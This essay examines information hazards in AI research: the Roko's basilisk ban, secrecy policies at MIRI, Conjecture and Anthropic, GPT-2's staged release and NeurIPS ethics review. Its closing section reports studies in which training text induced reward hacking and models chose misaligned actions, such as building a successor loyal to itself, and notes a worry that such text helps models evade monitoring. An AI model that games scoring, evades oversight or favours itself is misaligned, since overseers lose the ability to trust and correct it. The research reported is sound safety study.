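The anger explains the rebuke, and perhaps the deletion, but it doesn't easily explain a five-year ban. As another critic in the same thread observed, a ban that long suggests that Yudkowsky took seriously the possibility that someone could repair the argument. The ban may also have lasted because nobody was responsible for ending it.

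### Did LessWrong's users believe it?

A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added a passage to RationalWiki's article on LessWrong. The editor mocked the forum for censoring an idea too horrible to know about and told readers that "they really do believe that", having inferred this from Yudkowsky's comments. RationalWiki's later article is more careful. It acknowledges that neither Yudkowsky nor the forum endorses the basilisk, but says they accept almost all of the premises behind it.

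The 2016 survey partly supports each side. Of 1,469 people who gave an opinion, 72% said Roko's argument was incorrect, 5% said it was correct, and 23% said it was correct but that its conclusions did not apply for other reasons. The 5% may be too high, because a few people will agree with almost anything in a survey, and eight of the 75 people in that group had also said they didn't know what the argument was. Very few users, then, feared the basilisk, but a sizeable minority saw some merit in the argument, which people who dismissed the whole idea as ridiculous would have found almost as odd.

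Some critics also suspected that Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, profited from fear of the basilisk. Survey figures do not show that this fear raised any money. Respondents who believed the argument were about twice as likely as others to donate to MIRI, but they made up about 5% of respondents and gave about 5% of the money. Anyone capable of worrying about the basilisk probably also worries about AI in general, which could explain why they were more likely to donate.

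### Did the ban make the idea famous?

Coverage outside LessWrong suggests that the affair was more complicated than the plain case of the Streisand effect many accounts describe, in which an attempt to hide information makes more people look for it. When the *New York Observer* put the community on its cover in July 2012, the user who started a LessWrong thread about the article, *Faith, Hope, and Singularity*, thought the forum had received little press before. By May 2018 the basilisk was celebrity news, as in The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together*. In September 2026 Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* still opened with it, calling it popular among "hyper-rationalists, futurists, effective altruists".

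| Date | Where the basilisk appeared | Apparent prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2010 | RationalWiki's article on LessWrong | The ban |
| July 2012 | *New York Observer* | A feature on New York's futurists |
| February 2013 | Blog of the novelist Charlie Stross | The argument itself |
| July 2014 | *Slate* | The argument and the ban |
| November 2014 | The webcomic xkcd | A joke about AI |
| 2015 | A music video by Grimes | A character's name |
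| May 2018 | Vice, Live Science, The Conversation | Grimes's relationship with Elon Musk |
| August 2019 | BBC News | An article on the future of religion |
| July 2025 | *New York Times* | The Zizians |
| September 2026 | Defector | An essay about the tech industry |

The ban was the main subject only at first. That first RationalWiki passage is good evidence that the ban mattered, because the editor wrote about the censorship without explaining the argument. RationalWiki also notes that users had often posted far-fetched extensions of LessWrong's ideas, and that almost all of them were forgotten. Roko's post was more lurid than most, but it might have been forgotten too if Yudkowsky had ignored it.

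RationalWiki's editors, citing Google's search data, say that the name "Roko's basilisk" began to trend only in late 2012, more than two years after the deletion and a few months after the *Observer* story. Nobody used the name before February 2011, and people had earlier called it "the Forbidden Post", so these data leave out some of the early interest. Even so, the delay suggests that the ban would not have drawn wide interest without press coverage.

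A story in which hearing it dooms you would spread well even without censorship, since people enjoy sharing supposedly dangerous links. Yudkowsky's outburst also gave journalists something to quote, and The Conversation was still quoting it eight years later. He could have deleted the post without shouting at its author, but he did both on the same day, so no one can now separate their effects.

LessWrong's existing critics also helped spread the argument. A reply in the LessWrong thread *Where can I read about the Roko's Basilisk drama* (2022) attributes this to RationalWiki's high Google ranking at the time. According to the reply, journalists who looked up LessWrong found the basilisk on RationalWiki and repeated it, and later writers repeated the journalists. The 2016 survey gives this some support. Among respondents, who had some connection to LessWrong, 314 people (nearly a fifth) said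 they had read the argument on RationalWiki. Almost as many, 323, named Roko's post, and only 71 named a news article.

The ban probably gave Roko's basilisk its first audience outside LessWrong. The rest of its fame came from the strangeness of the story and the attention of critics and, later, celebrities. Nobody can say how famous it would have become without the ban.

The attention did lasting harm. *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*, a hostile review of Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the basilisk and the ban to suggest that the book's warnings about AI are unhinged. In the 2016 survey, the most common reason for calling such thought experiments dangerous was that they make everybody involved look foolish. One respondent complained that ridicule of the basilisk had stopped people from thinking about more plausible ideas in the same area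 of decision theory.

The affair is still weak evidence about suppression in general, because successful suppression attracts no attention. A commenter under Bensinger's post suggested that censorship might work 99% of the time and that the basilisk was in the other 1%. The same person said that an automatic filter on Reddit's technology forum had removed every post about Tesla for more than a year before anyone noticed. Another user doubted that active members could be fooled for long. If moderators quietly remove 100 topics and one removal causes a scandal, outsiders see one attempt at censorship and one failure. Correcting for this bias requires studies that also count unnoticed removals.

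Removing the post quietly would have been difficult in any case, because Roko was a prolific and respected contributor and other users had already read and replied to it.

### How Yudkowsky ran the ban

Yudkowsky decided on the ban alone, and he had a personal stake in it. Roko's post on Yudkowsky's forum had used Yudkowsky's decision theory to attack his plan for AI. Even if this did not influence him, outsiders could not rule out that he was silencing a critic.

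Yudkowsky also had no published criteria for deleting discussions. He later wrote *Meta deletion policy*, which he described as an attempt to codify the informal rules he had been following. Readers pointed out that its clause on information hazards excluded mental health reasons, so it did not cover the distress he had cited in 2010. Another clause did cover the basilisk, but only because it allowed moderators to delete discussion of any topic they had asked people to drop.

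The evidence cited in the policy was also doubtful. Yudkowsky claimed that 685 Japanese children had gone to hospital because of flashing lights in a *Pokémon* episode, and that most of them had seen the lights in news reports. He used this to show that repeating a hazard can do more harm than the original. A reader replied with an account in which 618 children were already in hospital within about 40 minutes of the flashes, before the evening news replayed the footage.

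Users could not properly debate the ban itself. They tried to discuss the basilisk in coded language, and moderators deleted some of those discussions too. When Yudkowsky announced the written policy, he added that he would probably have to delete the announcement soon. Bensinger blames this silence for much of the mythology around the basilisk, because the people who could have corrected the rumours were not allowed to discuss them on their own site.

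The ban had no end date. By late 2012 anyone could find the argument with a search engine, yet LessWrong kept the ban for almost three more years and published no refutation of its own in that time. Yudkowsky thought that experts should not even explain why a hazardous idea fails, in case someone then finds a way to repair it. That worry is reasonable while an idea is secret, but once this one was public, the rule mostly kept counterarguments from people who had already read the argument.

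Most of these faults would have been easy to avoid under rules like those Navaie proposed in 2026, which provide for an independent reviewer, written reasons, a date for reconsidering the decision and a right of appeal. Bensinger argues that if Yudkowsky thought someone might repair the argument, he should not have drawn attention to it by berating Roko in public, and if he did not think so, there was little point in continuing the ban. Yudkowsky could have written to Roko privately, replaced the post with a neutral notice and published a short refutation once the argument had spread. He later called removing the post "a huge mistake".

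## Nondisclosure policies at MIRI, Conjecture and other AI safety groups

Yudkowsky enforced the LessWrong ban without written rules. In November 2018 his research institute, MIRI, announced that it would keep its results inside the organisation unless someone decided to release them. Conjecture, a London company working on AI safety, published a much more detailed policy in 2022. Both groups feared that their research would help others build more capable AI before anyone knew how to control it.

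### Why safety research might be hazardous

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while capabilities research tries to make them more powerful, but a single discovery can do both. Connor Leahy, Conjecture's chief executive, thought poor alignment was one of the main limits on how useful AI models were, so even modest progress in alignment could remove an obstacle to more powerful models.

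In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, used two examples from mathematics to explain why the danger of publishing is hard to judge in advance. The first is interval arithmetic, which computes a lower and an upper bound for each answer instead of a single number. It makes rounding errors visible but doesn't speed up any calculation, so publishing it could hardly help someone build a more powerful AI. The second is probability theory, which can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself but was central to the discovery of machine learning. A successful theory of alignment might resemble either one, and MIRI could not tell which. The hazard was very speculative because the harm would come from later ideas that nobody had yet had.

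Soares also thought the danger depended on timing, because a new theory would have little time to influence anything if existing methods were already close to producing human-level AI. But MIRI's staff disagreed about timing, and Soares did not want a policy that was safe only if powerful AI came soon. In the years that followed, AI advanced mainly through methods that already existed in 2018, which makes the danger look smaller in hindsight.

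### MIRI's policy of 2018

MIRI called its research "nondisclosed-by-default". Staff would usually release a result only if they expected a specific safety benefit, whereas in most of science a researcher needs a reason to withhold one. The policy mainly protected a new programme seeking alternatives to gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks. MIRI hoped to find one that people could understand and direct more easily. Soares described the programme's general aims but declined to give technical details.

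Soares's most distinctive argument was that researchers who expected to publish were censoring themselves, avoiding whole areas of thought because they had not had time to work out where an idea might lead. They reported thinking more freely at closed MIRI retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would leave the room. The policy let them share ideas with colleagues first and consider the danger later, before any wider release. Unlike most benefits of secrecy, this one does not depend on the hazard being real, and Soares thought the policy helped even when the original fear turned out to be silly. The only evidence is what researchers said about their own thinking, and nobody compared the results of open and closed work.

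The other reasons were more practical. Writing for outsiders takes time, and Soares thought half-formed ideas were of little use to them. He compared MIRI's work to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, whose discoveries about electricity became much easier to use after James Clerk Maxwell put them into equations. Waiting would also let MIRI decide with better information what to release and to whom. Soares conceded that other people would have less time to build on the work and might waste effort rediscovering it.

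If outsiders could do little with the ideas, publishing them would have done little immediate harm. Soares's case for secrecy therefore depends on what someone might do with them years later, which is the hardest part to predict.

Staff could apply the policy flexibly. In *What I'll be doing at MIRI*, Hubinger announced that his research would remain public by default, an exception he had agreed with MIRI because he wanted to collaborate with the wider field. A commenter on his post understood the policy to mean that researchers could publish without any bureaucracy if everyone on the project thought the work should obviously be public. The aim was to relieve researchers of pressure to publish too early. The commenter also warned that people working in machine learning, where publication brings rewards, would often decide too quickly that something was obviously safe.

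### Conjecture's policy, clause by clause

Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) applies to employees, interns and collaborators. It covers only information that could speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level abilities. It expressly excludes information that would merely embarrass the company. This exclusion is valuable because people can easily hide bad news by calling it hazardous.

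Conjecture's policy gives five examples of what not to reveal. Three are code, techniques and theories that make it faster to train AI models. The other two concern techniques that are already public. Employees must not let outsiders know that Conjecture has used such a technique, or even that it is interested in one, because this would draw attention to the technique and so create an attention hazard.

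**Levels of secrecy.** Every project is secret, private or public.

| Level | Who may know | What it takes to move to the next level |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Individuals named on a written list | Agreement of every project member and the coordinator |
| Private | Named groups, such as Conjecture and one other laboratory | Agreement of every project member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
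| Public | Anyone | (Already open) |

Conjecture preferred to classify whole projects instead of single ideas, because ideas are hard to track. Harmless material therefore becomes secret along with the rest. A project's members can agree in writing to share particular details more widely.

Conjecture shares secrets on a "need to know" basis, even within the company. It argues that if each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is only 21%, compared with 77% for five people. Anyone who wants to bring in a new person must consult the project's leader and give the other members a chance to object.

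An "infohazard coordinator", who at Conjecture was Leahy, knows every secret and settles disputes. Anyone may ask for a new project to be secret, and the coordinator needs a good reason to refuse. The coordinator also judges whether a leak was deliberate or an honest mistake. A deliberate leak means immediate dismissal. If the coordinator is suspected of the leak, the next executive in line decides, perhaps with outside help.

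Under Conjecture's policy, moving a project from secret to public takes two rounds of agreement. When it published the policy, Conjecture was considering Yudkowsky, Hubinger and two other alignment researchers as outside advisers, but was still asking people whether they would serve. The policy allows public information to be made secret again but discourages it, partly because of the Streisand effect.

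Employees should not volunteer that they are keeping a secret. If asked directly, they should admit that they follow a policy of hiding certain information and explain why. The accompanying advice is less open, recommending that they steer conversations elsewhere so the question doesn't come up.

Commenters on the forum copy of Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* found several weaknesses. One feared that outside advisers would take months to answer and suggested that they agree to a deadline. The same commenter thought Leahy would struggle to plan strategy if nobody else knew all the secrets, and advised that at least two people should know them.

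Another reader noticed that a secret becomes harder to release as more people learn it, because each of them can block the release. Bostrom and colleagues' warning about vetoes applies here too. Conjecture deliberately accepted a bias towards secrecy because it thought a leak could be catastrophic. But it also states in its policy that sharing ideas makes alignment researchers more effective, so unnecessary secrecy would slow down the work it was founded to do.

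Conjecture published its nondisclosure rules partly so that people could hold it to them, and partly so that organisations with similar rules could trust each other with secrets. Outsiders can judge whether such rules are sensible but can't easily see whether a company follows them.

### Anthropic, EleutherAI and the call for a shared policy

Anthropic reportedly treats no area of research as automatically safe to publish. It weighs the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of accelerating AI, and sends difficult cases to formal review. This avoids MIRI's presumption of secrecy, but Anthropic has disclosed much less than Conjecture about who conducts the review or how they decide.

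EleutherAI, a volunteer group that builds open AI models and that Leahy helped found, worked in public, so a hazardous idea could spread before anyone had considered whether it should. Leahy thought the group had done very well at not pursuing every discovery, but that there were clear limits to what such an open community could contain. He said it had never released everything and would not have released a model of unprecedented size, for example. He wanted Conjecture's secrecy to give people time to decide whether to publish.

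Separate nondisclosure policies do not solve the unilateralist's curse. In *Needed* (2020), the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy called for common guidelines, partly because of the need for coordination. The guidelines would cover which results to publish, whom to ask for advice and what to do with a result too dangerous to release. Kosoy wrote that organisations might already have such rules but did not seem to share or coordinate them.

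One commenter doubted that anyone could write the rules in advance, since a new discovery is by definition unexpected. The commenter preferred that researchers talk to a few senior colleagues, and suggested publishing a doubtful result quietly under a pseudonym as a middle course. Someone else replied that software might later identify the author from their writing style, which would make the paper look more interesting than if it had been signed.

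Another commenter proposed a numerical rule, which treats progress in alignment and progress in capabilities as two quantities racing towards unknown thresholds. A researcher should publish a result only if it adds more alignment per unit of capability than research in general does. Kosoy pointed out that "research in general" has to include the researcher's own work. If everyone else produces 10 units of alignment and 100 of capability, a ratio of 0.10, and Kosoy's group produces 10 of each, the total is 20 to 110, or 0.18. A new result worth 1 unit of alignment and 9 of capability has a ratio of 0.11. That beats everyone else's average, but publishing it would lower the overall ratio slightly, to 21 to 119. The example shows why a group with a good record might withhold a result that another group should publish, although nobody has a way to measure these units.

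Participants also disagreed about who should write the guidelines. One thought it unwise for alignment researchers to decide among themselves what to hide from the rest of the AI field. Kosoy replied that most of that field's work was harmful, and that it was the group results should be withheld from. This is consistent if Kosoy is right about the danger, but it excludes from the discussion the people who could best correct a mistaken view of the danger.

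### The costs of secrecy

MIRI expected its policy to make it substantially harder to recruit and assess researchers, get scientific feedback and raise money. The effects on recruitment and fundraising are the easiest to check. At the end of 2017, MIRI planned to hire about ten research staff over two years. MIRI (2019) reported a net gain of eight, with a ninth due to start in February 2020, and credited "huge donor support". A year later, its finances were good enough for it to skip its winter fundraiser.

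MIRI evidently grew despite its secrecy, though it might have grown faster without the policy. The figures don't measure how well it could assess the people it hired. Donors may have kept supporting MIRI because its earlier publications had earned their trust, even if they could not judge the undisclosed work. If so, a new organisation could not expect the same support.

The effect on the wider field is less certain. One reader, in *On MIRI’s new research directions*, thought the policy made sense for an organisation interested only in research progress, but was a very bad way to build a field. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* suggests that one central organisation could reconcile secrecy with collaboration by sharing research internally but not publicly, and criticises MIRI for falling short of this.

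MIRI also limited what its researchers shared with each other, according to Jessica Taylor, a researcher there from 2015 to 2017. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, Taylor (2021) recalls that managers told researchers not to ask what their colleagues were working on, because anyone with a secret project might have to reveal that they had one. They were to ask an executive instead, who would connect people with similar projects. Taylor also recalls being discouraged from writing a blog post about when human-level AI might arrive, on the grounds that discussing the question could bring it closer. All this happened before MIRI announced its nondisclosure policy in 2018, so it may not describe how MIRI applied that policy later.

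Taylor had a psychotic episode in October 2017. In a second essay, *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), Taylor names secrecy as one of several causes. Researchers were thinking about terrible possibilities, including an AI that tortured people, and often felt unable to discuss them. They were also supposed to believe that their own ideas might be extremely dangerous. According to Taylor, Soares said the pieces needed to build AGI probably already existed, refused to explain further, saying that would be dangerous, and suggested that Taylor work it out alone.

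Soares replied that Taylor was truthfully reporting what she remembered, but that he recognised some of the conversations and felt misunderstood. He later said he had not meant that the pieces were likely to exist, or that either of them was likely to produce a working design. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander disputed the causes of the harm, attributing a series of breakdowns, including Taylor's, mainly to the influence of another social circle. Taylor and the person Alexander had held most responsible both rejected this.

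The replies mostly concern the meaning of particular conversations and the causes of the breakdowns, a medical question that readers can't settle from these posts. They do little to undermine Taylor's account of the rule against asking colleagues about their work. Some commenters defended that rule, pointing out that military contractors and intelligence agencies routinely keep secrets from their own staff. One added that an organisation has to set up secrecy before it has a dangerous result, because afterwards may be too late.

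Taylor's best answer was that the rule hid only who had a secret project, and that knowing this would tell a rival very little about AI. MIRI could have let people say they had a secret project without describing it. Conjecture's policy generally allows this, so it avoids at least that part of the problem.

Conjecture also acknowledged that secrecy is emotionally hard, especially for young employees whose friends are mostly colleagues. It considered giving people some open work alongside their secret projects, and letting a trusted person know enough about a project to offer support. Two employees outside top management volunteered as confidants. But the same document says the company should by default avoid employing people who have difficulty keeping secrets, which gives employees under strain a reason to hide it. A commenter on Taylor's first essay who had done classified work described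 a similar fear that people who reported mental health problems might lose their security clearance.

### What became of the policies

The research that MIRI's policy was designed to protect "largely failed", in Soares's words. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported limited progress, and its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced that MIRI was scaling the work back. MIRI continued to publish other research in the meantime, including work by Hubinger and Kosoy.

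In January 2024 MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, went further in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, writing that alignment research was very unlikely to advance fast enough to prevent human extinction. MIRI turned to policy and public outreach, the kind of work that Soares had said in 2018 it would leave to others. Because persuading the public requires publishing arguments, nondisclosure now applied to much less of MIRI's work.

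It is less clear what became of Conjecture's rules. The company promised to review them every quarter, and one reader asked for a report after six months but noted that secrecy might make it hard to write. The published version still dates from July 2022, so it doesn't show whether staff followed or changed the rules in later years. Leahy said that Conjecture's policy did not affect EleutherAI and that EleutherAI would continue its open work.

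Anthropic was still withholding some results in December 2026, when it restricted access to its research on weaknesses in widely used cryptography. This fits the case-by-case approach but does not show that Anthropic was using the same review procedure. Navaie was still proposing a standard set of release options and review committees in 2026, which suggests that the field had not agreed on shared guidelines such as Kosoy's.

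### Should researchers publish interpretability work?

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside AI models, such as which internal components produce a particular answer. It could help people detect a model that is deceiving them. It could also show engineers why a model performs badly and how to improve it.

In *If Interpretability Research Goes Well, It May Get Dangerous* (2023), Soares supported interpretability research but encouraged researchers to keep it private once they understood models well enough to advance capabilities significantly. He thought it more urgent to stop people from publishing work aimed directly at greater capabilities.

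Others stress the drawbacks of secrecy. Many interpretability researchers work at universities or on their own and rely on published methods to check claims about models they did not build. Engineers have also made most of their progress by using more computing power and testing many designs, neither of which requires understanding what happens inside a model. *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?* (Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023) concludes that no single answer fits every result. It recommends showing work that might greatly advance capabilities to a few trusted people first and publishing the rest widely.

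Interpretability research has informed new designs in documented cases. In 2022 Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that components called induction heads might explain much of a model's ability to learn from the text it is given. An induction head looks for an earlier appearance of the current word and predicts that the same word will follow it again. If a story has mentioned "Anna Keller" and "Anna" comes up again, the induction head predicts "Keller".

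Later that year, Fu, Dao and colleagues used this finding in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* to improve state space models, which can process long texts with less computation than the usual design. They turned the induction head's job into a small test, found that existing state space models did badly on it, and designed a new component that did well. Poli and colleagues used similar tests to develop another design in *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023). This design matched the usual one's quality with 20% less training computation, at least on passages of about 2,000 word-pieces. Gu and Dao's *Mamba* (2023) also used an induction-head test, and AI21 Labs built a commercial model partly from Mamba components the following year.

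These cases show that interpretability can be useful for capabilities, but it is much harder to say how much difference it made. Fu and colleagues also used an older memory test, which exposed a closely related weakness, so they might have reached the same design without Anthropic's paper. Their design also made text processing more efficient in general, which is some distance from a specific dangerous ability. The best conclusion is probably close to Hobbhahn and Chan's: a finding that immediately suggests a better design deserves private discussion before publication, but these examples do not justify withholding interpretability research in general.

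### Did secrecy delay anything dangerous?

There is no public evidence on whether withholding research at MIRI, Conjecture or Anthropic delayed a dangerous AI capability. MIRI's disappointing results suggest that it had little to hide, but an idea that failed to make AI safer might still have made it more powerful.

When MIRI announced its policy, Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that it was useful for one organisation to take this step because others could learn from the consequences (*Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*). They did learn something about the policy's effects on staff and recruitment, but almost nothing about its intended benefit.

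To show that secrecy worked, an organisation would have to establish that the withheld idea was effective, that other people lacked it, and that they would have used it if they had known. An outsider can't check the first point without seeing the idea, and the other two depend on what would have happened if it had been published. Taylor noticed that at MIRI the information needed to judge whether the secrecy was justified was itself secret, so staff and donors had to rely on the leaders' judgement. Until MIRI reported its own failure in 2020, a donor could hardly tell whether the undisclosed research was succeeding or failing. MIRI deserves credit for that report, but a less candid organisation could have kept quiet about the failure.

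Organisations could measure part of the benefit of nondisclosure by keeping sealed records. An organisation would write down each withheld idea and publish a digital fingerprint of the text, a short code that does not reveal the contents but can later be used to prove that the text existed on that date. The organisation could open the record when someone else publishes the same idea. Suppose a laboratory seals 20 ideas, and within three years other groups publish 12 of them, on average ten months after the sealing date. Reviewers would then know that secrecy had delayed publication of those 12 ideas by at most about ten months on average, and could judge whether any of them mattered.

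The other eight would remain ambiguous, since they might be important ideas that the laboratory had kept secret or ideas that nobody else thought worth publishing. The record would also create a risk, because anyone who stole it would have all the laboratory's most worrying ideas in one place. Conjecture was wary enough of written records to recommend that staff share secrets aloud where possible, which would leave a future auditor very little to examine.

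## GPT-2, conference ethics review and text that models train on

MIRI and Conjecture decided privately what to publish, so outsiders can learn little from the results, but other machine-learning researchers have made such decisions in the open. In 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but held back the larger versions, and in 2020 a leading conference began rejecting papers on ethical grounds. Since 2025 safety researchers have also debated whether to withhold writing about AI misbehavior because models may learn to misbehave from it.

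### GPT-2's staged release

GPT-2 could continue a prompt with coherent paragraphs of English. OpenAI trained four versions, with between 124 million and about 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that OpenAI feared people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others by email and automate abuse on social media. The hazard was speculative, and OpenAI admitted it was unsure how to characterise the risk of cheaper disinformation.

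OpenAI released the smallest version of GPT-2 in February 2019, the next in May, the third in August and the largest in November. Meanwhile, it gave four research groups controlled access to the larger versions. One group studied how susceptible people are to machine-written disinformation, and another studied how extremists might use the model. OpenAI chose these partners itself. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later proposed that a neutral board decide who gets early access to a model, partly because outside auditors might otherwise fear losing access if they shared unflattering results.

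OpenAI also monitored websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. It found some talk of misusing GPT-2 and a few explicit plans, but no clear sign that anyone was sharing malicious code. The people involved seemed to understand little about machine learning, and the talk had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attribute the talk to media attention after the announcement. If they are right, the announcement created a small attention hazard, which is the term A in the test for withholding.

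The monitoring is weaker evidence about how dangerous the model was, because it could not detect misuse by governments or skilled criminals, and because few people outside OpenAI had a model of the largest size for much of the period.

Outsiders soon built similar models. Connor Leahy, then at the Technical University of Munich and later Conjecture's chief executive, planned to publish his own copy of GPT-2 but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Students at Brown University published a similar model before OpenAI released its largest version, partly to show that it was feasible. Leahy's restraint therefore made little difference, as the unilateralist's curse would predict. OpenAI concluded that secrecy was no longer workable, because it had already described the model and motivated people could reproduce it.

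GPT-2 is most informative about the chance that withholding works, which is part of D in the test. That chance fell sharply within nine months. A delay might have hindered people who could not train a large model themselves, but they no longer needed to once the Brown students published. Leaks can end a staged release even sooner. In 2022 Stability AI began by letting people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, without downloading it, and the model leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

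Some researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get publicity. Outsiders can't settle its motives, but the months of monitoring and outside research suggest that the concern was at least partly sincere. OpenAI could have attracted less attention by releasing the small version without mentioning the others, but then nobody else could have questioned its decision to withhold them.

Far more powerful models are now in general use, and anyone with suitable hardware can download models many times the size of the largest GPT-2. The fear about GPT-2 itself looks exaggerated in hindsight, but wider fears about language models were better founded. *Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) notes that AI developers now publish reports of fraud, influence operations and other misuse. OpenAI hoped the delay would give the public time to grow more sceptical of what it read, but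 nine months probably made little difference.

### What researchers say they would accept

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading conferences. The survey ran in September and October 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the largest GPT-2. Of the 3,030 people contacted, 524 (17%) completed at least part of it. Most (59%) agreed that research institutions should practise "pre-publication review", including 20% who agreed strongly. But the survey described this as a norm or policy of seriously discussing the ethics of publishing, so the answers don't show that researchers would accept a veto.

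In the same survey, 84% said researchers must always share a general description of their methods, but only 22% said this of the trained model. OpenAI had withheld the part that the fewest respondents said must be shared. This matters for C, the harm from lost trust and uncorrected errors. Withholding a model probably damages trust less than withholding an idea, because an idea hazard usually lies in the general description that most researchers think everyone should publish.

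The Partnership on AI, a consortium of technology companies, academics and civil society groups, was working on publication norms at the time. Its project explored staged release and internal review, and Salesforce drew on the project when deciding to publish its own language model. In 2021 the Partnership recommended that research leaders look for harmful consequences early in a project and commend researchers who identify them. It also asked conferences to set up a separate review for risky papers. The advice to start early matches the main lesson of the H5N1 case, but following it was voluntary.

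### Ethics review at NeurIPS

In 2020 NeurIPS required authors to describe the broader impact of their work, and warned that it might reject a paper on ethical grounds "regardless of scientific quality or contribution", as quoted in *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*. Ethics reviewers examined 13 papers that had strong technical reviews but had raised ethical concerns, and the conference rejected four. (*Examining responsibility and deliberation* (2022) states that NeurIPS could not reject a paper on ethical grounds alone that year, which conflicts with the call for papers.)

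The conference then widened the review and rejected fewer papers. In 2021 technical reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that the main track rejected one paper on ethical grounds and accepted eight on condition that the authors dealt with the concerns. All eight eventually appeared. In 2023 reviewers flagged 502 of 13,321 submissions, or 3.8% (NeurIPS, 2023). *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025) reports 21,575 submissions to the main track but gives no ethics figures. At the 2023 rate, reviewers would have flagged about 800 of them.

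The fall in rejections was partly deliberate. Bengio and colleagues call the reviews "educational, not prohibitive", and *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) says the reviews were not meant to punish or exclude. NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* reserves rejection for rare, gross violations.

Most flagged papers had little to do with information hazards. In 2023 the most common concern in the main track was discrimination and bias, with 122 papers, followed by privacy and security with 91. Reviewers flagged 76 papers for inappropriate applications or impact, the category most likely to include dangerous ideas. Of the cases Bengio and colleagues describe, the closest to a hazardous publication is a paper that shows how to attack an AI system already in public use when its authors haven't properly warned the people responsible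 for the system. Warning them privately would usually be enough to address the problem.

The flagging was also unreliable. In 2021 NeurIPS sent 882 papers to two independent committees each. The first committees flagged 23 papers and the second flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Random flagging would have produced an overlap of about 0.6 papers, so the committees were responding to something real, but each set of committees missed most of what the other flagged. Even when two ethics specialists reviewed the same flagged paper, they disagreed about a quarter of the time on whether it raised an ethical issue. The organisers found other problem papers late in the process by searching for keywords, which works for a familiar subject such as facial recognition but can't catch a new kind of hazard.

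### What a conference can stop

A conference can reject a paper, or ask its authors to change the text, warn an affected company or restrict access to their code. Authors have good reason to comply because acceptance helps their careers. But many researchers post a preprint, a public version of the paper, before the conference decides. NeurIPS lets authors distribute preprints of their 2026 submissions as they see fit, provided they don't name the conference. ICML says that having a technical report online doesn't break its 2026 rules on anonymous review.

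Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, described a way to make AI models behave better or worse by changing the text they learn from. By February 2026 they had released a preprint and offered readers the models and data, and ICML included the paper as a poster that year. They acknowledged that someone could use the method to make models worse, but thought there were simpler ways to do that. If an ethics reviewer had disagreed, ICML could have refused the poster, but anyone could still have read the preprint.

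Under the test, then, a conference withholding a paper has almost no chance of working once a hazardous preprint is online. Conferences probably have more influence through rules that authors know before they post anything. For example, a requirement to warn the owner of a vulnerable system first would affect the preprint as well as the final paper.

### Whether writing about misaligned AI makes models misaligned

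Developers pretrain a language model to predict huge amounts of text, much of it from the internet, before training it to act as an assistant. In March 2025 Alexander Turner, a researcher at DeepMind, argued in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* that pretraining may teach a model how AIs are supposed to behave. A model trained to predict blog posts about powerful AIs with bad goals might be more likely to adopt bad goals. Turner called for tests and told the publication Transformer, in *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, that the idea was still "pretty hypothetical".

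Turner also warned that training text might make models better at getting around security and monitoring. This second danger is closer to a data hazard because it depends on technical details. A single accurate description of a monitoring system might help a model, whereas it would presumably take a lot of text to give a model a general expectation that AIs are wicked.

Researchers at Anthropic had already reported preliminary evidence. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on invented documents about whether Anthropic's Claude models engage in reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing it properly. The documents discussed the behaviour without demonstrating it. According to *Consider keeping your threat models private*, a forum post about the study, documents describing Claude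 as a frequent reward hacker roughly doubled the rate of reward hacking in the largest model. Documents claiming the opposite lowered the rate, and Anthropic's standard safety training cancelled the increase.

Tice and colleagues ran the first controlled experiment on pretraining itself. They compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters and about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of ordinary training text. One model learned from unfiltered text and another from text without most discussion of AI. The other two learned from unfiltered text plus about 1% invented documents, in which AIs in high-stakes situations behaved badly for one model and well for the other. Each model then chose between two actions in thousands of scenarios, such as building a successor loyal to its developers or to itself. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any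 training as an assistant.

| Training text | Scenarios covered by the invented documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

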